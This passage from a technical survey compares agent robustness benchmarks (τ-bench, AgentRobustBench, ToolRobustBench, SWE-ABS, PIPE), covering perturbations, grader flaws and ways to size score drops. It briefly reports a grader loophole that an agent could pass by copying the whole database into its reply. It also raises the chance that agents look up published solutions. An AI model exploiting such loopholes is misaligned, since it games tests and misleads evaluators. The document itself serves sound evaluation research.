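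This can hide much of the damage from a perturbation. Suppose an agent correctly leaves the database alone in 13 of the 19 tasks that call for no change and solves 18 of the 31 that require action, for a clean score of 62%. A perturbation then confuses the agent, and it often does nothing, so it passes 18 of the 19 but only 9 of the 31. Its score falls by 8 points, to 54%, although it solves half as many of the tasks that require action. Reporting the two groups separately would reveal the loss.

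Zhu and colleagues found another flaw in 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of shop tasks. The grader for these tasks only checks whether the agent's replies contain certain text from the database, so an agent can pass by copying the entire database into its reply.

Wrong answers in the benchmark cause a different distortion. Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit by Cuadron and others that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26. If an agent fails all 24 faulty tasks in both versions, and passes five fewer valid tasks in the perturbed version, its score drops 19 points on the valid tasks but only 10 on the full set. The ratio of perturbed to clean score is the same on both sets. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the two sets, accuracy was considerably higher on the corrected one, but robustness was not consistently better.

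Participants in the human study also often disagreed with the grader about whether a task had succeeded. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those it passed. Some of these disagreements may be due to flaws in the grader, but a customer can also be happy with a refund that the policy forbids.

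A designer should correct the original tasks before generating variants, then rerun the agent on the corrected originals. If the designer fixes errors only while recomputing end states for the variants, the variants will be fairer than the originals. That alone would raise the score on the variants and could hide a real drop in performance.

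## Tool-calling benchmarks: changing API names, schemas and responses

Benchmarks such as BFCL isolate the tool calls that customer-service agents make during a conversation. Most tasks need only one or two calls, so researchers can change a single name or field and see the effect fairly directly.

### One tool, changed six ways

ToolRobustBench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, includes a simulated route finder. This is its schema, with a simplified description:

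```
Tool:         calculate_route
Description:  Finds a route between two places.
Parameters:   origin, target, profile
Response:     origin, target, profile, distance_km, duration_min
```

For a metro trip from "hotel" to "expo", the tool returns 9 km and 22 minutes. A designer could change it in these ways:

| Change | Example | Does the agent still have all it needs? |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed tool | calculate_route becomes plan_journey | Yes |
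| Renamed parameter | profile becomes transport_mode | Yes |
| Reworded description | "Works out how to get from one place to another." | Yes |
| Near-duplicate tool | find_route, for car journeys only, appears beside it | Yes, if the descriptions state the difference |
| Restructured response | {"trip": {"from": "hotel", "to": "expo", "mode": "metro", "km": 9, "min": 22}} | Yes, under new labels |
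| Missing response field | The response omits distance_km | No, unless another call supplies the distance |

A name can also carry information. If calculate_route became svc_17, the agent would have to rely entirely on the description, and a vague description might not be enough.

### AgentRobustBench: variants modelled on bug reports

AgentRobustBench draws its 199 tasks from five benchmarks: 74 from API-Bank, 51 from ToolEyes, 32 from BFCL, and 21 each from RoTBench and ToolAlpaca. Its 3,522 variants come from 22 kinds of change, each of which Zhou and colleagues tie to a fault reported on GitHub or to a published finding. In one report, a user's typo ended up in the name of a nonexistent tool, and the software crashed. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name, and OpenAI's agent software hung.

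Every report was rechecked, and two that described something else were replaced. No exact match was found for four of the 22 kinds of change. The reports show that such faults happen but not how often, so an average over all 22 kinds doesn't estimate performance in deployment.

The study covers 21 models, mostly open ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's o4-mini. These are the average drops:

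| Category | What changes | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typing errors, reworded requests and descriptions | 3 |
| Action | A second tool with the same name, or several related tools | 15 |
| Transition | The first call returns an error | 29 |
| Reward | A rival tool competes on name, cost or speed | 41 |

Larger models scored higher on the clean tasks, but their scores didn't reliably fall less when the tasks were perturbed. LoopTool's 32-billion-parameter model lost 51 points in the reward category, compared with 43 for its 8-billion-parameter version.

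The grader accounts for part of the reward figure. In two of the six reward changes, the variant adds a copy of the right tool under an abbreviated name and accepts only the copy. One task asks for the capital of Brazil. The model called country_info.capital, which was still on the list, and failed because the grader accepted only cou_info.cap. The request gives no reason to prefer the copy. These two changes lowered scores by about 55 points on average, and the other four by about 31. For o4-mini, the two changes lowered scores by 60 points, and the other four by 10 to 16.

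The two scores also cover different tasks. The six reward changes produced 696 variants, an average of 116 tasks each, whereas the clean score covers all 199 tasks. If the missing tasks were easier than the rest, leaving them out explains part of the drop.

### New names and new wording

Changing a tool's name or description usually lowers success only slightly. In ToolRobustBench, which covers 16 tools and 14 kinds of change, average success fell from 0.979 on clean tasks to 0.491 under heavy changes, but renaming contributed little to the drop. Averaged over the three strengths of change, success was 0.930 with renamed tools and 0.927 with more abstract descriptions.

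With light changes to names and descriptions, the models scored about as well as on clean tasks, but with heavy changes they averaged 0.84.

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) found even smaller effects in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*. They use "interface drift" to mean changes to a tool's description, schema or neighbouring tools that don't change what the tool does. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, which hides the request in a conversation between several people. Outdated examples in the descriptions lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, and schema changes, such as renamed parameters, lowered it by 0.7.

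These drops are too small to distinguish from noise, because the clean score itself varied between 75.7% and 76.7% when it was measured afresh for each comparison. The test was also easy in one respect, since each original task offered only one tool and a misleading description couldn't lead a model to choose the wrong one.

To check that their changes were realistic, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared them with 11 entries in the change logs of Notion and Stripe, which both offer public APIs. Six entries directly matched a change to documentation or parameters, and three resembled an added or merged tool. The other two were larger redesigns that the study doesn't cover.

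Rewording made little difference even when the model had several tools to choose from. In AgentRobustBench, paraphrased tool descriptions lowered accuracy by an average of 0.3 points. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) reworded both the tool descriptions and the system prompts for ten models with seven or eight tools each. Accuracy with ordinary structured calls rose from about 68.4% to 69.9%. With the paper's own format, in which the model writes "yes" or "no" beside each tool, it fell from 89.6% to 85.3%. The test used only 32 different user messages, so neither change is strong evidence.

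*On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025), an earlier study of BFCL, reworded users' requests and, in a second test, added related tools. According to Zhou and colleagues, performance fell by 13% to 19%, with many errors due to mismatched parameter values. These results appear to conflict with those of AgentRobustBench, where paraphrasing the request lowered accuracy by only about two points.

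The graders may explain much of the difference. If a reworded request says "NYC" and the stored answer says "New York", an exact comparison marks a sensible call as wrong. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor themselves conclude that existing evaluation methods have serious weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues avoided such mismatches in their paraphrases by telling the model that wrote them to leave names, dates and numbers unchanged. But the typing errors they added sometimes still caused them. One changed a patient's name to "Jonh", although the instructions ruled out changes to names. Typing errors lowered accuracy by about eight points.

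Strict comparisons can also hide a loss. Mistral Small's score on DICE-BENCH rose from 74.0% to 77.7% after interface drift. Chattopadhyay and colleagues inspected the 23 tasks it had apparently gained and found that the grader had rejected 15 of the original answers because of their formatting.

### A similar tool beside the right one

Adding one distracting tool to the DICE-BENCH tasks lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 71.0%, nearly as much as all the changes combined did. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that a growing list of tools deserves more attention than revised descriptions or parameter names.

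The combined changes hurt performance more on BFCL, where the researchers added three distracting tools per task and changed descriptions and schemas more heavily. Of 200 tasks, Qwen3.5-9B failed 45 that it had solved in their original form. GPT-4o-mini's score fell only 2.5 points, from 86.5% to 84.0%.

All 45 failures were invalid or incomplete calls, which often lacked the tool's name. The model usually hadn't called the wrong tool, since a complete call to a distracting tool would have passed the validity check.

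The researchers then gave the model a report of what was wrong with its call and let it try again. Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 80.5%, and the model recovered 33 of the 45 lost tasks. In a separate run, repeating the request without a report raised accuracy only from 59.0% to 61.0%. The model evidently already had the information it needed for the recovered tasks, so these failures look like brittleness rather than harder tasks. Some of the gain is unrelated to drift, though, because the second attempt also fixed 12 tasks that the model had failed before any change.

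Descriptions matter more when a model can choose between several suitable tools. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues found that certain edits to a tool's description can greatly increase how often models choose it over alternatives. This is consistent with the small effects of paraphrasing, since a neutral paraphrase gives a model no new reason to prefer a tool, and in many tasks only one tool is suitable.

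Names can mislead in the same way. In some reward variants of AgentRobustBench, the user wants the cheapest or fastest option, and a rival tool has "Budget" or "Fast" in its name but a higher cost or longer wait in its description. Accuracy fell by about 36 points with these names and by about 26 when the rival's name ended in a neutral "1" instead. The attractive name seems to account for about ten points of the drop, and the need to compare the descriptions for most of the rest.

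### Restructured responses and missing fields

In ToolRobustBench, changing a tool's responses lowered success far more than changing its name or description. Average success was about 0.62 under even light changes to responses, compared with 0.84 under heavy changes to names and descriptions. Across all strengths of change, success averaged 0.460 when responses were restructured and 0.142 when evidence was missing.

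The 0.460 is surprising, because a restructured response can keep every value, and reformatting the airline records in τ-bench hardly affected most models. Grading may explain the difference. A τ-bench agent only has to act on the records, and the grader checks the database. In ToolRobustBench, the model has to return the expected result, which for the route task is a whole record with fields such as distance_km. A model that reports the right distance may fail just because it uses the field's new label.

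When a response is missing evidence, the task may be impossible for any agent. In the human check described earlier, an annotator could recover at least part of the answer from 41 of 60 such responses (68%). Zheng and colleagues compare this with the 27.8% success rate of the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the missing-evidence tasks.

The grader gives no credit for partial answers, so the comparison overstates the annotator's performance. Even if we count all 41 as solvable, a perfect agent would score only about 0.68. At least 30 of the 84 points lost would then be due to information that no longer existed, and the true share is probably higher. However, the annotator judged from the response alone, while the models also had the request, which may have helped them in a few cases.

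The models also had only one chance to get the data. Each task consists of a single call and a judgment about its result, and the grader checks for the original answer. An agent in deployment could repeat the call, try another tool, or tell the user that the distance was missing. The light variants do reveal a weakness, but the overall figure of 0.142 shouldn't count as a measure of robustness.

False information lowered success less than missing information did. Success averaged about 0.61 when the response contained outdated values, conflicting values or several competing candidates. These responses often still included the correct value.

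### Errors, retries and schema drift

In the transition variants of AgentRobustBench, the model gets one more turn after the error message. These are the average drops across the 21 models:

| Error message | Drop in points |
|---|---|
| Response can't be read | 14 |
| Timeout | 15 |
| Server error | 23 |
| Response doesn't match the schema | 30 |
| Too many requests | 43 |
| Credentials rejected | 49 |

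o4-mini lost 4 points after an unreadable response and 64 after a "too many requests" error. These figures give little support to Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the type of error matters less than the model.

Much of the variation probably comes from the scoring, which gives credit only for calling the correct tool again. Retrying is sensible after a timeout. But if a server has rejected the user's credentials as invalid or expired, the same call will presumably fail again, and a good agent would score zero for telling the user instead of retrying.

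For the schema error, the model gets a message about extra or missing fields in the response, but never sees the response itself. The variant therefore tests whether the model retries, but not whether it would cope with a new format.

*ReliabilityBench* comes closer to a real test. Its software can run the call and return an altered response to the agent, and it treats schema drift as a fault that retrying won't fix. However, the experiments test only timeouts, rate limits and partial responses separately, while schema drift and other faults appear only as part of a mixture. Success was lowest under rate limits, at 2.5 percentage points below the mixture, but each condition had 80 runs, so the difference is only two runs.

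Faults hurt performance less overall in this benchmark. When roughly 15% to 20% of calls failed, success fell by 7.5 points for ReAct, a simple design that alternates reasoning with tool calls, and by 10.0 points for Reflexion, which adds reflection on past failures. Reflexion also recovered from a smaller share of faults (35 of 52) and needed more extra calls to do so.

These agents met a fault on only some calls and could continue for several steps, whereas AgentRobustBench interrupts every task and allows one further turn. Agents that can keep trying may still fail if the fault recurs. When Zhou and colleagues let a timeout recur up to three times, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 14.6%, from 47.7% with a single timeout.

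### Training on randomized variants

Robotics researchers often train a robot in many randomly altered simulations so that the real world looks like one more variation. Zhou and colleagues applied this idea, known as domain randomization, to tool calling. In an existing reinforcement-learning recipe for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, they replaced the roughly 4,000 clean training examples with perturbed ones covering the 16 kinds of change that don't require an error during the run.

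| | Trained on clean examples | Trained on perturbed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy on all variants | 40.4% | 46.3% |
| Drop, observation | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Drop, action | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Drop, reward | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Drop, transition | 31.5 | 23.1 |

The smaller transition drop is the most interesting result, because the model never saw an error message in training. Failed runs fell from 808 to 702 out of 1,194. Failures in which the model made no call fell from 380 to about 240, while failures with a wrong call rose slightly. The researchers plausibly attribute the improvement to greater persistence. But the scoring rewards persistence even where it's useless, such as after rejected credentials, where accuracy rose from 10.6% to 21.6%.

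Training transferred less well to unfamiliar reward variants. Training on examples with only observation and action changes raised accuracy on reward variants from 18.8% to 23.0%, while a training set of the same size that also included reward changes raised it to 30.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the same kinds of change as the test. None of the training mixtures reduced confusion between tools with the same name.

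### Losses from names and losses from information

The comparable changes fall in a fairly clear order, although the tasks and models differ. The figures are drops in percentage points.

| Change | ToolRobustBench | Interface drift on DICE-BENCH | AgentRobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool or parameter names | 5 | 1 | – |
| Altered descriptions | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Similar tools added, or existing ones made more alike | 8 | 5 | 9 |
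| Restructured response | 52 | – | – |
| Missing response fields | 84 | – | – |

The two large figures come from one benchmark, whose grader may exaggerate the first and whose missing data explains part of the second. The small figures are also limited, because these tasks list only a handful of tools with descriptions. A coding agent has to search through thousands of names, which is probably why renaming lowered performance more on SWE-bench. Experiments with renamed actions suggest that models trained on runs with particular tool names may also depend on those names more.

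Restoring the original information and rerunning the task can show whether renaming a tool removed information the agent needed. Zheng and colleagues did this for 30 tasks with altered names and descriptions. GPT-5.4-mini solved 21 of them at first, and all 30 once an explicit alias appeared beside each new name. The same control could be used for missing fields, for instance by letting the agent repeat the call and receive the complete response. If the agent still failed, the missing data would not explain that failure.

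## Sizing the score drop and comparing drops across studies

The score drops described so far range from zero to more than 80 percentage points, but some are given in percentage points and others as percentages of the clean score. Some also partly reflect how researchers chose the tasks, set the limits or graded the results.

### Points or percent

On WebArena, the GPT-4o agent that Kara and colleagues tested solved 12.4% of tasks normally and 3.7% when a network error interrupted it. This result gives two drops:

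absolute drop = 12.4 − 3.7 = 8.7 percentage points

relative drop = 8.7 ÷ 12.4 = 70%

Both figures mean that the agent went from about 82 solved tasks out of 660 to about 24, though the second sounds far worse. The same paper also reports drops as multiples. It describes WebVoyager's fall from 42% to 30% under server errors as a 1.4× drop, which is 12 percentage points, or a 29% relative decline.

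A drop reported as a percentage may be in percentage points or relative to the clean score. The abstract of *AgentRobustBench* states that reward changes reduce accuracy by roughly 40%, but Zhou and colleagues mean percentage points. The 21 models they tested averaged 66% on the clean tasks, so the relative drop is about 62%.

The choice between absolute and relative drop matters most when clean scores are low. An agent can't lose more points than it had, so a weak agent's absolute drop is always small. But its relative drop can be large, because even a few lost tasks can be much of a low score.

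In Sun and colleagues' desktop tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 4.2% to an average of 2.3% over the nine corruptions, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell from 24.2% to 18.1%. Claude looks three times as robust in absolute terms, having lost 2.0 points to UI-TARS's 6.1, but about half as robust in relative terms, having lost 47% of its score to UI-TARS's 25%.

The 47% is also fragile, because Claude solved only about 16 of the clean tasks.

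Xu and colleagues use relative drops so that models with low clean scores don't look robust just because they have fewer points to lose. They also do so because APEX-Agents gives partial credit and Toolathlon doesn't, so a point means something different on each benchmark. But an average relative drop depends on how it is calculated. On Toolathlon, the ten models' average score fell by 26.4%, while the average of their individual relative drops was 29.9%, because some of the weakest models had the largest relative drops. Publishing every model's clean and perturbed scores lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

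### Tasks chosen because the agent solved them

If a researcher runs each task once, perturbs only the ones the agent passed and counts the clean score on those as 100%, the score will probably fall even if the perturbations make the tasks no harder. An agent that solves a task with probability 0.8 will fail one time in five on a rerun without any perturbation.

The effect is larger when the benchmark includes tasks that the agent solves only occasionally, since some of those pass the first run by luck. If p is the agent's chance of solving each task, the expected score of the selected tasks on an unchanged rerun is

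sum of p² ÷ sum of p.

Suppose an agent has an 0.8 probability of passing each of half the tasks and a 0.2 probability of passing each of the rest. It scores 50% on average every time it runs the full set. On the tasks it passed in the first run, however, it will average 68% in the second, an apparent drop of 32 points from 100% with no perturbation.

Real agents vary in this way. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated runs of OSWorld tasks and found that reliability depends on how clearly the task is specified and how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs.

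OSWorld-Noisy shows how much assuming a perfect clean score can inflate the drop. Of its 300 tasks, 86 were included because UI-TARS-1.5-7B had occasionally solved them. When Zhou and colleagues retested the model on these tasks without noise, it solved only 73.3%, even with eight attempts at each. With noise it solved 66.3%, a drop of 7.0 points. Assuming a clean score of 100% would have given a drop of 33.7 points.

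On the other 214 tasks, the model went from solving five to solving four. Choosing solvable tasks therefore makes a test more sensitive, and does no harm if the researcher then remeasures the clean score on them. The result describes only those tasks, not the whole benchmark.

Selection can also mislead people who read individual failures. Some of the 30 DeepSeek-V4-Flash failures that Xu and colleagues read may have been unrelated to the edit, because a single clean run can't show that the model solves a task reliably.

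### Limits on steps, tokens and time

An action limit that is ample for the clean version may be too tight for the variant. Chen and colleagues' limit of 250 actions left room for most of DeepSeek-v4-Flash's extra work on the altered repositories, where it averaged 100 actions per task. A limit of 100 would have ended many of the longer runs early and probably made the six-point drop much larger.

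The number of steps per run can show whether a step limit is a plausible cause of a score drop. Under network errors, scores collapsed on both WebArena and WebVoyager. WebArena runs became much shorter because the agent gave up, so the 20-step limit can't explain the drop. On WebVoyager, the average run grew from 17.1 steps to 24.4, with a limit of 30, so many runs probably did reach the limit.

Time limits can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues stop each APEX-Agents run after 30 minutes, so a slow model's score may drop more when a change adds steps, even if the model handles the change well.

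If the agent doesn't know its action limit, a run of up to 250 actions also shows what would have happened with a limit of 50 or 100, so separate runs aren't needed. The researcher can plot the number of tasks completed against the number of actions taken, with one curve for the original benchmark and one for the perturbed version. If the perturbed curve eventually catches up, the change mostly made the tasks longer. If it levels off below the original, the agent still can't complete some tasks even with the extra actions.

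A failure to finish within the budget still matters to a company that pays for every step, but it is a finding about cost, and a larger budget might fix the failure.

### Graders that accept wrong answers

*SWE-ABS* (2026) shows how far scores can fall when only the grading changes. It ran stricter tests on 11,041 repairs that had already passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The repairs came from earlier runs by 30 leading agents.

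To build the stricter tests, a language model first writes tests for code that the reference repair affects but the original tests never run. It then writes plausible but wrong repairs and adds tests to catch any that still pass.

One task asks for a change to how Django passes a database password to another program. Django has to pass the password as text, but the original test only tried passwords that were already text, so 25 repairs passed even though they would fail on a numerical password.

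The new tests rejected 2,184 repairs, or 19.8%. The 30 agents each lost between 10.6 and 18.4 points, with an average loss of 14.6. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell to fifth.

A manual check found that new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks were too strict because they required details specific to the reference repair, and the researchers corrected them. When they excluded the new tests for those 53 tasks, the average drop was still 11.2 points.

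The number of errors a study finds depends on how thoroughly it searches for them. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had already found inadequate tests in 26 of the same 500 tasks. Its additional tests lowered the scores of the same 30 agents by only 0.7 points on average. *UTBoost* also found that the program reading the test logs sometimes treated a comment as a test name, so the grading software can be wrong even when the tests are sound.

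The comparison is uneven if a perturbed variant has new, stricter tests and the original keeps its old ones. The score could then fall by 15 points without any change in the agent's work. No model lost that much on SchrodingerRepo, which avoids this problem by using the original tests for both versions.

If the tests for the original and perturbed tasks are equally weak, they can hide a drop in performance, because an agent's repair may get worse under perturbation and still pass. A researcher who has saved the agents' repairs can grade both sets with stricter tests without running the agents again.

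### A minimal procedure

1. Choose the tasks before looking at any results. If the choice depends on earlier successes, discard those runs and measure the clean score again.
2. Use the same model version, scaffold, limits and grader on both sides. If the variant needs a proxy or translator, run the clean tasks through it with the changes switched off, as Kara and colleagues did.
3. Make several variants of each task and run the clean version equally often. Chen and colleagues used three variants per task, and Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. A single variant may be unusually easy or hard.
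4. Compare the versions task by task and give an interval for the drop.
5. Publish both scores, both drops, the steps and tokens used, and the share of runs that reached a limit.

Step 4 needs to count gains as well as losses. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once in each version, and 15 change from success to failure while 5 change the other way. The drop is 10 points. If L is the share of tasks lost and G the share gained, the standard error is

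√(L + G − (L − G)²) ÷ √(number of tasks),

or about 4.4 points here. The 95% interval runs from roughly 1.5 to 18.5 points, so the true effect could be slight or severe. With 500 tasks and the same shares, it would run from about 6 to 14. Zhou and colleagues publish intervals for AgentRobustBench, and o4-mini's drop under observation changes is 4.9 points, plus or minus 7.1. It may not have lost anything.

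Averaging several runs of each task reduces the noise from the agent, but the benchmark needs more tasks to reduce the uncertainty about whether its tasks are typical.

Token use is best reported alongside the success rate because either can mislead alone. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's success rate fell by only six points on the altered repositories, but its input tokens per solved task rose nearly fourfold, from about 1.4 million on the canonical repositories to 5.5 million. On WebArena, network errors reduced input tokens per solved task from about 323,000 to 197,000. The agent looks more efficient only because it abandoned most tasks almost immediately.

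### The studies side by side

The drops in this table follow from the scores shown. Where a row covers several models, the scores are averages.

| Study | Source benchmark | Change | Models | Clean | Perturbed | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, SchrodingerRepo | SWE-bench Verified | Report, names, order and code | 3 | 54.7% | 46.2% | 8.5 | 16% |
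| Li and colleagues, RepoMirage | SWE-bench Verified | Import chains, decoys, moved constants | 8 | 66.8% | 49.8% | 17.0 | 25% |
| Honarvar and colleagues, Evolve-CTF | Cybench and Intercode | Four kinds of inserted code | 9 | 98.0% | 64.0% | 34.0 | 35% |
| He and colleagues | WebArena | Shuffled page attributes | 1, in 3 agents | 34.5% | 31.0% | 3.5 | 10% |
| Kara and colleagues, WAREX | WebArena | Network error | GPT-4o | 12.4% | 3.7% | 8.7 | 70% |
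| StressWeb | Its own sites | Unannounced double click | 8 | 54% | 26% | 28 | 52% |
| Zhou and colleagues, OSWorld-Noisy | OSWorld | One interruption | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 22.7% | 20.3% | 2.4 | 11% |
| Sun and colleagues, AgentHijack | OSWorld | Nine corruptions | 9 | 11.1% | 7.8% | 3.3 | 30% |
| Wang and colleagues, AgentNoiseBench | τ²-bench | User noise | 25 configurations | 64% | 56% | 8 | 13% |
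| Wang and colleagues, AgentNoiseBench | τ²-bench | Tool noise | 25 configurations | 64% | 42% | 22 | 34% |
| Zhou and colleagues, AgentRobustBench | Five tool-calling benchmarks | 22 kinds of change | 21 | 66.3% | 44.1% | 22.2 | 33% |
| Zheng and colleagues, ToolRobustBench | Its own tasks | 14 kinds, medium strength | 7 | 97.9% | 72.4% | 25.5 | 26% |
| Pu and colleagues, LHAW | MCP-Atlas | Missing details, no questions allowed | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 53 | 53% |
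| Xu and colleagues, AgentPerturb | APEX-Agents | 12 kinds of edit | 10 | 70.3 | 55.0 | 15.3 | 22% |
| Xu and colleagues, AgentPerturb | Toolathlon | 12 kinds of edit | 10 | 25.0 | 18.4 | 6.6 | 26% |
| *SWE-ABS*, for scale | SWE-bench Verified | Stricter tests only | 30 agents | 73.6% | 59.0% | 14.6 | 20% |

The two AgentNoiseBench rows are the safest to compare, because the models, tasks and grader are the same. The AgentPerturb rows share their models and scaffold, but their grading differs, so only their relative drops are comparable.

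Rows that merely share a source benchmark are much harder to compare. RepoMirage's drop is twice SchrodingerRepo's, but the two studies tested different models. Both OSWorld studies tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but its clean score was 24.2% in AgentHijack and 22.7% in OSWorld-Noisy, where it had eight attempts at each task and should have scored higher. OSWorld-Noisy removed 69 of the 369 tasks, and AgentHijack gives its step limit as 10 in one place and 15 in another. When the same model's clean scores differ like this, a difference of a few points between the drops means little.

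Ranking the remaining rows by the size of the drop would mostly reflect how disruptive the designers chose to make their perturbations. Wang and colleagues tuned their noise to hurt agents' performance, while Zhou and colleagues designed the desktop interruptions to be easy to recover from.

Within individual studies, agents lose little when a change leaves all the information in place and adds little work, and much more when it removes or falsifies information or makes a familiar action fail. StressWeb's agents lost 4 points to untidy markup and 28 to the double click. AgentRobustBench's models lost 3 points to typing errors and rewording and 29 to failed calls, although the scoring exaggerates the drop from failed calls.

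A perturbation can preserve a task's meaning and still cause a large score drop. The code that Evolve-CTF inserted never changed what a program did, but it gave agents far more to read and lowered their scores by 34 points. Renaming a large repository also removes no information, but it makes the right file harder to find.

It is still unclear whether stronger models lose less. Xu and colleagues compared models' relative score drops with their scores on a general capability index. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3 ranked highest on the index, and their average drop was less than half that of the other seven models. GPT-5.6-Sol lost 5.7% on APEX-Agents and 12.6% on Toolathlon. However, the trend was not statistically significant with ten models, and DeepSeek's two models differ by one point on the index but lost 4.4% and 46.6% on APEX-Agents.

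## Testing whether a drop comes from memorization

A lower score on a variant can have causes other than memorization, such as added difficulty, misleading new names or a wrapper that hides a file the agent needs. An agent with internet access may also have been looking up published solutions to the original tasks, and new names would make those solutions harder to find.

The remedy is to measure the drop twice, once on material the model has probably seen and once on material it can't have seen:

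effect of exposure = drop on exposed tasks − drop on unexposed tasks

A difference of differences compares a model's drop on tasks it may have trained on with its drop on tasks it did not. If a faulty translator ruins one run in fifty, it lowers both perturbed scores, and subtracting one drop from the other removes most of its effect. The comparison also works with one set of tasks and two models, only one of which trained on the material. Both versions assume that, without exposure, the perturbation would have lowered both scores by the same amount.

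### The SchrodingerRepo control

Chen and colleagues provide the figures for such a comparison with GPT-5.4-mini:

| Tasks | Canonical | All four changes | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| SWE-rebench, 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0 |
| Difference of differences | | | 11.2 |

Taken at face value, the whole drop comes from exposure. However, the agent solved only 19 of the 110 newer tasks, so the zero is very uncertain. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of their difference is

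√(2 × 0.173 × 0.827 ÷ 110) ≈ 5.1 points,

and the 95% interval is about ±10 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent lost 24% of its clean score. The same relative loss on the newer tasks would be about 4 points, or four or five tasks, which is well inside the interval. The control therefore can't rule out that the changes hurt both sets of tasks equally in relative terms.

Comparing the runs task by task would narrow the interval, but perhaps not enough to rule out a 4-point loss. Since the two scores are equal, as many tasks must have changed from success to failure as from failure to success. If three tasks changed in each direction, the paired interval would be ±4.4 points, which is still too wide. The researchers don't report how many changed. Without pairing, narrowing the interval to ±4 points would take about 690 newer tasks.

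The low clean score on the newer tasks also distorts the difference of differences. Suppose the changes make 24% of otherwise successful runs fail, for reasons unrelated to memory. The agent's score would fall by 11.2 points on SWE-bench Verified but only 4.1 on the newer tasks, because it had fewer successes to lose. The difference of differences would then be 7.1 points even with no memorization. Choosing exposed and unexposed tasks with similar clean scores avoids this distortion, and comparing relative drops reduces it.

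It's also unclear what the newer tasks control for, because the model's training data may include their repositories even though it can't include their solutions. A bug reported in 2026 can be in code that has been public for ten years. Chen and colleagues found that the changes increased interaction on these tasks more when the repository was old and widely used. This suggests that the model had learned some of the repositories and worked faster when it recognized them.

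### PIPE: the same model before and after training

A cleaner test controls exposure directly by training a model on a benchmark's interface and comparing it with the same model before training. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* does this with PIPE, the renaming wrapper described earlier. Trajectory-SFT means fine-tuning a model on recorded runs, usually from a stronger agent. The comparison tests whether the model learns what the actions do or only learns to repeat their names.

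PIPE covers 16 environments, six from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym. They include household chores, science experiments, shopping and database queries, all in text. PIPE tests each agent with three versions of the action names: the originals, synonyms ("press" for "click") and meaningless symbols such as "z2". The prompt always describes what each action does.

The most dramatic results come from AgentBench's version of WebShop, where the score reflects how well the chosen product fits the request:

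| Model | Trained on AgentBench runs | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | Yes | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | Yes | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70B | Yes | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Agent-FLAN | Yes | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Not known | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Not known | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | Not known | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |

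The four models trained on this interface almost stopped working, while GPT-3.5 improved. But GPT-5-mini's performance also collapsed when the names became symbols, so that version may be hard to use even without training on the original. The study also doesn't test the Llama 2 models from which AgentLM was made, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from other differences between the models.

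The AgentGym experiments avoid this mismatch. The researchers trained two Qwen3 and two Gemma 3 models on AgentGym runs and tested all four before and after. These are averages over the four models, with synonyms and symbols combined:

| Environment | Before: original | Before: new names | After: original | After: new names | Difference of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 50.4 | 44.6 | 83.5 | 57.3 | 20.4 |
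| ALFWorld | 31.6 | 32.1 | 45.6 | 26.7 | 19.4 |
| WebShop | 16.2 | 12.6 | 86.9 | 76.4 | 6.9 |
| TextCraft | 62.5 | 57.5 | 67.5 | 61.8 | 0.8 |
| SQLGym | 11.4 | 6.8 | 11.1 | 11.2 | −4.6 |

The last column also equals the part of the training gain that depends on the old names. In SciWorld, which simulates science experiments, training raised the average score by 33.1 points with the original names but only 12.7 with new ones, so about 60% of the gain disappeared. In ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, trained models did worse than untrained ones once the names changed. In WebShop, the gain was much larger, and about 90% of it remained with new names. Training increased the drop for all four models in each of these three environments.

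The runs show that one cause of the drop is that trained agents keep using the old action names. In an ALFWorld task with "go to" renamed to "navigate to", the trained agent wrote "go to desk 1" and received an error message that gave the correct name. Its next action was "go to drawer 1". In SciWorld, the trained version of Gemma 3 4B used old names 13 to 14 times per task, compared with at most 0.15 times before training.

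A model that has never trained on a benchmark's runs may still have seen parts of its interface elsewhere. In SQLGym, the only name to change is the conventional marker that opens a block of SQL code. When a synonym replaced it, Gemma 3 4B used the old marker almost seven times per task before training and 0.4 times after. The old marker is common in online text about programming, where the model could have learned it.

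### When the agent may use either name

PIPE rejects old names, so it penalizes a habit even if the agent understands the new ones. The researchers therefore also listed both names as valid and counted which the agent used, a measure they call Interface Reliance:

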